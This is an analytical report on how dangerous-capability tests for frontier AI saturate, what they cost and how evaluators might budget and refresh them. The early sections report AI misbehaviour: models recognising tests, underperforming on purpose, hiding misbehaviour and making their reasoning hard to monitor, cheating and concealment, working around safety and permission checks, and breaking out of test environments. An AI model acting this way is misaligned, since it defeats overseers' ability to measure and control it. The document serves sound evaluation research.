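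Other findings make the second explanation hard to dismiss. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

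Looking inside a model can partly show whether it behaves better because it recognises a test. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 that were linked to recognising a test. The model then went along somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results hardly changed. This suggests that recognition had hidden some misbehaviour, but not much. The method works only on patterns that researchers know how to find, and it requires access that outside evaluators rarely have.

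Open misbehaviour can even be reassuring. METR argues that because OpenAI detected and reported cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, it would probably also notice more serious tendencies. METR would therefore worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but it makes a test that finds little misbehaviour hard to interpret. Evaluators need evidence from outside the test to tell whether a model is safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour.

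### Whether fresh, realistic items help

New test items solve the problem of leaked answers. But a model may still recognise a test if the new items use the same simulated company and style of instructions as the old ones, and a loophole in the scoring software affects new items as much as old ones. Evaluators therefore have to refresh the simulated setting, the instructions and the scoring as well as the items.

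Realism has helped more in measuring propensities, as Petri's more plausible scenarios and OpenAI's replayed conversations showed. In capability tests, it matters less whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, unless it underperforms on purpose. The main benefit of realism in these tests is that succeeding at the task resembles carrying out a real attack.

Realistic hacking tests can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Slater told Axios that models often try to break out of closed test environments. Evaluators therefore have to make the test network resemble a real one while isolating it from all real networks, and that isolation becomes harder to maintain as models get better at hacking.

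Real use is the most realistic source of evidence. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A test of 3,000 runs would have had at most a 26% chance of including at least one such case, even if it had perfectly matched real use. Monitoring can cover far more runs than a test suite, but it starts only once people are using the model.

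Adding fresh, realistic items to a test makes failures and misbehaviour easier to see, but the test can again rule out a danger only while the best models still fail some of those items.

### How often developers retest, and with how much time

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. It also issues risk reports that cover all its models and safeguards together. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may omit costly work such as uplift trials. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires lighter evaluations between releases.

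Testing at each model release currently means testing often. METR's summaries for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 appeared 12 and then 10 weeks apart. At that pace, a new test that takes three months to build will miss at least one model.

Outside evaluators get little time in each round of testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week to examine Opus 4.6 for biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version. The table shows what outside evaluators worked with during 2026.

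| Evaluation | Access | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on Claude Opus 4.6, February | One week | Expert probing of biology skills |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5, June | Remote access to the model | 38 software tasks, one research task and the general trend |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Remote access, including raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend |
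| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days, with visible reasoning | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Remote access to an early version | One research task, a questionnaire and an interview |

As the tests became less informative, evaluators relied more on what developers told them. METR (2026) ran only a few tasks of its own on Mythos 5.1, to complement Anthropic's information. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its finding of a substantial improvement mainly on one task and on Anthropic's answers. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, although it later published a separate assessment with much more internal information.

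Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage cap. Suppose the cap allows 20 long agent runs a day. Ten business days then yield 200 runs, and even if none shows a dangerous behaviour, the upper limit on its rate is still 1.5%. Time pressure affects developers too. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use that role to influence its own results.

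AI companies still choose whether to give outside evaluators access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI could legally block METR's conclusions if they depended on its confidential information, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release.

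### Acting without a clear result

Developers already respond to saturated tests in four ways, each with different weaknesses. Harder automated tests give a score for every release but can saturate within months. Uplift studies measure how much a model actually helps people, but they are slow, small and easily distorted by changes in procedure. Expert judgement can cover skills for which nobody has written a test, but it varies between experts, and company staff have a stake in the answer. Developers can also apply safeguards as a precaution before any of these methods gives a clear result.

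Anthropic takes a precautionary approach to biology and hacking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos. The company keeps the stricter biology safeguards even though it judges its models to be below the higher threshold. An error in the capability tests therefore matters less, because the safeguards are already in place.

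Precautionary safeguards burden legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It still blocks sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. To loosen safeguards safely, a developer needs to know how many dangerous requests would get through. Precaution therefore shifts part of the testing from the model to its safeguards, and those tests also become outdated.

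Restricting customer access does little to reduce autonomy risks, since a model that automates research would do so inside the company. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead treated the model as if it might already have crossed the autonomy threshold, and prepared a report on how it might commit sabotage and what would prevent this.

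## Dividing a budget between coverage, freshness and secrecy

Precautionary safeguards limit the harm from a missed capability, but evaluators still have to decide which tests to pay for. The same money could buy test items for a new kind of attack, replace ageing items, or fund a private set that no developer has seen. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) proposes a formula for how much warning a set of tests provides, which makes these uses easier to compare. The paper illustrates the formula with invented numbers.

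### The chance of missing a crossed threshold

The theory puts all tests on one scale of severity, y. In a hacking suite, level 2 could mean breaking into an unpatched server and level 8 taking over a well-defended network. Every AI system has a true level, y_t, that evaluators can't observe. The system fails every test above that level, and it may also fail tests below it because tests and elicitation are imperfect. Evaluators use the level of the most severe test the system passes as their estimate, so the estimate is a lower limit on y_t.

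A sensitivity rate, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each severity. Suppose the scale consists of thin slices of width Δ. If a system's true level lies above a slice at severity u, the tests in that slice reveal this with a probability of about r(u) × Δ. Evaluators miss the crossing of a danger threshold y* only if the system fails the tests in every slice between y* and y_t. If the slices are independent, the chance of this is the product of all the factors 1 − r(u)Δ. For thin slices, each factor is almost exactly e^(−r(u)Δ), and multiplying the factors adds their exponents:

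P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y_t

The integral is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the true level. When the rate is constant, the integral equals the rate times the distance. An integral of 3 leaves a 5% chance of missing the crossing, just as 3/P runs leave a 5% chance of missing a behaviour with prevalence P.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and let the system's true level rise to 10. They compare a suite with high, constant sensitivity to one a quarter as sensitive. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their reported results, so the chance of a miss is exp(−2 × 5) for the better suite and exp(−0.5 × 5) for the weaker one. They then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to write good tests above level 6, where both rates fall to 0.1. The chance of a miss becomes exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or exp(−2.4), for the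 better suite and exp(−0.9) for the weaker one.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when evaluators do detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | below 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 levels |

The weaker suite's average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 levels when its upper tests get worse, because many late detections become misses, which the average leaves out. This drop could be mistaken for an improvement, so an evaluator who reports detection lag should also report the share of missed crossings.

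The theory measures lag in levels of AI progress rather than in time. If models gain a level every four months, a lag of 1.5 levels lasts six months. If progress doubles in speed, the same lag lasts three months, but the undetected system is just as far past the threshold.

### Funding tests near the frontier and above it

Bova and colleagues find that if evaluators spend all their money on tests close to the level of today's best models, where new results are most likely, their estimates of capability fall further and further behind the actual level. Evaluators choose the difficulty of the next tests based on past estimates, which were too low, so they set each new round too low as well. A trend based on these estimates would also make a sudden acceleration harder to recognise.

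Putting all the money into tests at and above the danger threshold has a different weakness. If the rates in the example are reversed, sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and high only above it. When a system reaches level 6, a full level past the threshold, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is exp(−0.1), or 90%. The more sensitive tests then detect it quickly, but the average lag is about one level longer than if sensitivity were high throughout. Evaluators also see no upward trend before the threshold, so they have no time to prepare a response. They might cut the budget because nothing dangerous seems close.

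Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting each period's budget between tests near the estimated frontier and more severe ones. The more severe tests limit the lag, while those near the frontier show how fast models are approaching the threshold. The right split depends on how far away the threshold is and how uncertain the estimate is. They also warn against starting late, because evaluators would then have to build the same sensitivity in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

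### Several dangers, shared blind spots and false alarms

The theory's least realistic assumption is that severity falls on a single scale, since a model can be strong in one dangerous skill and weak in another. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities, such as long-term planning with deception.

A practical fix is to give each danger its own scale and threshold. The formula then gives more weight to coverage than to depth. Suppose the hacking tests have a total sensitivity of 3 above their threshold and the autonomy tests have 0.5. The chances of missing a crossing are then 5% for hacking and 61% for autonomy. If the evaluators can add another 0.5 units, using them on hacking cuts the chance of a miss there to 3%, while using them on autonomy cuts it to 37%. They should choose hacking only if a missed crossing there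 is more than ten times as harmful or likely. A danger with no tests has a total of zero, so evaluators will certainly miss it however good the rest of the suite is.

The multiplication also assumes that the tests fail independently. If a model recognises the test environment and underperforms on purpose, all the tests may miss the capability together. If there is a 10% chance of this, the chance of a miss is at least 10%, however many tests are added in the same environment. Using different environments or better elicitation can reduce this risk.

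False passes are a particular problem for an estimate based on the hardest test passed. Suppose 50 tests lie above a system's true level and the system has a 1% chance of falsely passing each one. The chance that at least one false pass raises the estimate is 39%. Bova and colleagues assume that false passes never happen, so their estimate can't come down after a false pass raises it. Requiring a second success on a similar new item would cut the 39% to about 0.5% if the errors are independent, but it would also reject some genuine successes.

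Nobody can yet give values of r(y) for a real suite. Bova and colleagues concluded that they could not work out the rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. Evaluators could get a rough figure by testing systems whose ability they already know. If 20 model versions can all do tasks between levels 5 and 6, and the suite reveals this for 17, the total sensitivity in that interval is −ln(3/20), or about 1.9. This procedure is an illustration, and it cannot estimate sensitivity at levels that no known system has reached.

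### What it costs to write, check and run items

According to Esposito and Zhang, each further step in the difficulty of test items costs more than the one before. A suite that follows the frontier would then become more expensive with every generation of models.

Their pay data support only part of this. Professionals on micro1's platform earn on average 15–25% more per hour than in their main job, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earn 35–50% more. Tasks in the hardest quarter pay about 28 percentage points more than those in the easiest. Harder work evidently costs more per hour, but these figures don't show that the cost rises faster and faster as tasks get harder, which the theory assumes. The number of hours probably matters more than the rate, since mathematicians spent weeks on single FrontierMath problems. Money may not be enough, either. Lambert (2026), in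 *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

Checking adds a cost for each item. If five engineers each spend two hours on an item at $100 an hour, the review costs $1,000, so 60 new items cost $60,000 to check before any model is tested on them.

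Computing costs vary far more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, did 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for running one model or agent through a suite once.

| Suite | What one pass involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
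| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming tasks | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 tasks for a general assistant | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering tasks, up to eight hours each | $140 to $840 for computing hardware alone |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

These are prices for single runs. Repeating the nine-benchmark study eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. The wide ranges come from the choice of model, the software around it and the limit on how much text it may process. Spending more doesn't always produce a higher score. On a web-browsing suite, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Evaluators looking for a model's upper limit should therefore try several set-ups on a few items before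 they pay for many repeats of one. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of programming agents, warns that costs taken from reports or small samples may not match the cost of a full run, so a budget needs some margin.

Secrecy costs money for access agreements, isolated computers and staff to oversee both. It also prevents evaluators from saving money by sharing full records of their runs, since those records would reveal the private items. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay for the same runs because they publish only final scores. It estimates that sharing each expensive run between two groups would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. Evaluators can get some of these savings and keep some secrecy by sharing only scores while an item is in use, then complete records when they retire it.

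### Why cheaper AI doesn't make frontier tests cheap

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a science examination cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level and slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

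METR (2026) distinguishes the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score from the score a model reaches at high expenditure. The 13-fold fall concerns the first, but evaluators running a danger suite need the second because they want to know the most a new model can do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models.

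Other ways of measuring prices also show a slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted the posted prices of AI services for quality and found a decline of about 52% a year. It also found that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used grew faster than the price of text fell. Evaluators pay for whole tasks, so the per-task trend is probably a better guide to their bills than the 13-fold fall.

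Some parts of testing get cheaper, such as running a judge model or a simulated user that is already good enough for its job, but so does the dangerous capability. If a new kind of attack costs $10,000 per success when a model first manages it, a 13-fold fall over a year would bring that to about $770, which many more people could afford. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for paying for expensive tests early for this reason. It puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

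### Saving runs with subsets and adaptive tests

Many items in a large suite are largely redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening tests and cites evidence that, in several widely used suites, less than a fifth of the items gives nearly the same results as the full set. For question-and-answer suites, Hugging Face reports that evaluators can cut compute 100- to 200-fold and keep almost the same ranking of models. For agents, the reduction is only 2- to 3.5-fold.

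The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, because a task with pass probability p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 90%. The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks. Across different tests, rankings from the best subsets correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable, explaining as little as 54% of the variation between agents when those agents differed from the ones used to choose the tasks.

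That is a serious limitation for danger testing, because a threshold depends on the actual score, not the ranking. Ndzomga recommends reserving full runs for the start of a suite, drift checks and major changes in capability.

Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, the software starts with a random item and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then picks the unused item most informative at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stops the test when the standard error is small enough. The standard error is 1/√I, where I is the total information from the items answered. To reach a standard error of 0.2, I must be 25, which takes 100 items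 at a pass rate of 50% but 278 at a pass rate of 90%.

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the previous answer, so the runs can't all happen at once. A hundred agent runs of two hours each take more than eight days in sequence. The software that Kapoor and colleagues built can run tasks in parallel and finish in hours. Choosing items in batches of ten, and running each batch in parallel, would take 20 hours. Adaptive tests also use the most informative items repeatedly, which exposes them to every leading developer.

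Both methods can miss rare failures. Suppose only three of 100 items reveal a model's ability to switch off security monitors. A random subset of 20 has a 51% chance of containing none of them. Ndzomga's filter would exclude all three if earlier models nearly always failed them, and an adaptive test may never select items whose difficulty is so far from the model's general ability. Ling and colleagues note that methods based on past results may lose much of their advantage over random sampling after large changes in models. A new dangerous capability is likely to come with such a change.

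*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money within each run by predicting the outcome and stopping before the agent has finished. It largely preserved success rates and rankings on three agent suites, but stopping early misses any unusual success or attempt to hide a mistake that would have come later. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on whole suites that evaluators skip, and estimates how reliable each prediction is. These predictions help evaluators choose what to run next, but past scores are, by definition, bad at predicting surprising skills.

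A short panel is usually good enough for sentinel tests on many ordinary variants. It should include the most informative items, a few very hard ones and a small random sample. The leading models and any variant with important new tools need the full suite.

### How often to refresh

Refreshing a suite too often wastes money replacing items that are still useful, but waiting too long leaves evaluators with a poor warning system. The following calculation illustrates this tradeoff using a rule that businesses use for restocking goods. The rule is not an established method for AI suites.

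Let a refresh cost F, and let T be the number of months between refreshes. Refreshing then costs F/T a month on average. Suppose that a stale suite causes losses through late or wrong decisions, and that the monthly loss rate starts at zero after a refresh and grows by L every month. The total loss over one interval is LT²/2, so the average is LT/2 a month. The total cost per month is

F/T + LT/2

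Its slope is −F/T² + L/2, which is zero at the lowest point. Solving for T gives

T = √(2F/L)

With F = $300,000 and L = $200,000 per month per month, T is √3, or about 1.7 months.

| Interval | Refreshing, per month | Average staleness loss, per month | Total, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 1.7 months | $173,000 | $173,000 | $346,000 |
| 2 months | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
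| 3 months | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 6 months | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |

Nobody has measured L, the loss assigned to missing a danger, but moderate errors in it matter little. If L is really four times the assumed value, the best interval is half as long, and evaluators who keep to 1.7 months incur a total loss about 25% higher than necessary.

The time it takes to write items can matter more than the interval between refreshes. If every new set is already three months out of date when it comes into use, losses are $600,000 a month higher throughout. The best interval stays the same, but this extra loss exceeds all the other costs combined. Paying for faster writing and checking may then be a better investment than refreshing more often.

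Evaluators may be able to extend the life of an old suite. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's ability by comparing its transcripts on a saturated suite with transcripts from models of known ability. This could raise T by slowing the loss of information. The estimate would be least reliable for a model more capable than all the reference models, because it would require extrapolation.

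### When capability jumps between refreshes

The formula assumes that models improve steadily. If the best score on an index normally rises by 14 points a year, it rises by about two points in 1.7 months. A new model that beats the previous best by six points makes the suite as outdated in one day as about five months of normal progress would. With the same figures for F and L, the monthly loss immediately rises by about $1 million. If the model appears a week after a refresh, evaluators who keep to the schedule lose roughly $1.5 million more than they had planned by the time of the next refresh.

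Such jumps are realistic. On Globaia, a site that charts the best model's capability score, the score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The site leaves open whether the latest jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, and a fixed refresh schedule works badly in either case.

A better rule sets a maximum interval between refreshes and adds triggers for an earlier one. Evaluators could refresh as soon as any model passes half of the hardest items, or when a score exceeds its forecast by a set margin. These triggers help little if writing new items then takes three months, so evaluators also need a reserve of finished items well beyond what current frontier models can solve. Bova and colleagues recommend the same investment for shortening detection lags.

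### Dividing $5 million

Suppose an organisation has $5 million a year to test for dangerous hacking and unauthorised break-ins. It expects 1,000 model variants, eight of them leading models. All prices and shares in this example are invented, but the cost per run is in line with the published figures.

| Use | Budget | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel tests | $500,000 (10%) | 100 runs on each of 1,000 variants at $3 a run, and $200,000 for staff to follow up alarms |
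| Full suites | $1.5 million (30%) | Tests of 60 flagged variants at $17,000 each, and $60,000 of extra elicitation for each leading model |
| New items | $1.8 million (36%) | Six refreshes a year, each with 60 items at $5,000 an item |
| Open-ended search | $700,000 (14%) | Automated auditors, human red-teamers, and the work of turning their findings into tests |
| Private reserve | $500,000 (10%) | 60 very hard items at $7,000 each, and $80,000 for isolated computers and outside inspection |

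The sentinel tests are deliberately crude. Even if all 100 runs are maintenance jobs, they have only a 63% chance of catching a break-in that happens in 1% of jobs. The full suite costs $17,000 per variant because it includes eight attempts at each of 100 servers, at $10 an attempt, and 3,000 maintenance jobs at $3 each. The 3,000 jobs are meant to catch behaviours that occur about once in 1,000 runs.

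The extra $60,000 for each leading model pays for a few long, well-supported attempts at realistic attacks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators can't repeat such experiments hundreds of times, and that ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to early warning. A few attempts are still worth the money because one genuine success can show a capability.

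Refreshing every two months costs only 1% more than refreshing at the formula's best interval, and it is easier to organise. In each refresh, 40 of the 60 items could be close to the level of the best models and 20 above it. The reserve covers even higher levels. The organisation uses it only after a jump in capabilities or for a final decision about a threshold, and then replaces the items it has shown to a developer.

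If open-ended searches keep finding behaviours that no item covers, the organisation should move money from refreshing items to search. If checks show that items have leaked, it should spend more on the reserve and access controls. If scores are high and there is no sign of leaks, harder items are a better use of the money.

Faster progress requires more frequent refreshes. If L doubles, the best interval falls to 1.2 months and the refresh budget rises from $1.8 million to about $2.9 million a year. The best split also depends on the number of variants. An organisation that tests only the eight leading models needs hardly any sentinel tests and could spend most of that $500,000 on elicitation. If the developer already applies its strictest safeguards, another test just above the threshold can't change much, so the money would be better spent on testing the safeguards or looking for the next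 threshold.

An organisation with only $500,000 would do better to run other evaluators' suites under an access agreement and spend its own money on testing for one danger that nobody else covers. It shouldn't give each use a tenth of these amounts, because a single refresh would cost $300,000 and a tenth of the reserve would be six items, too few to support a decision.
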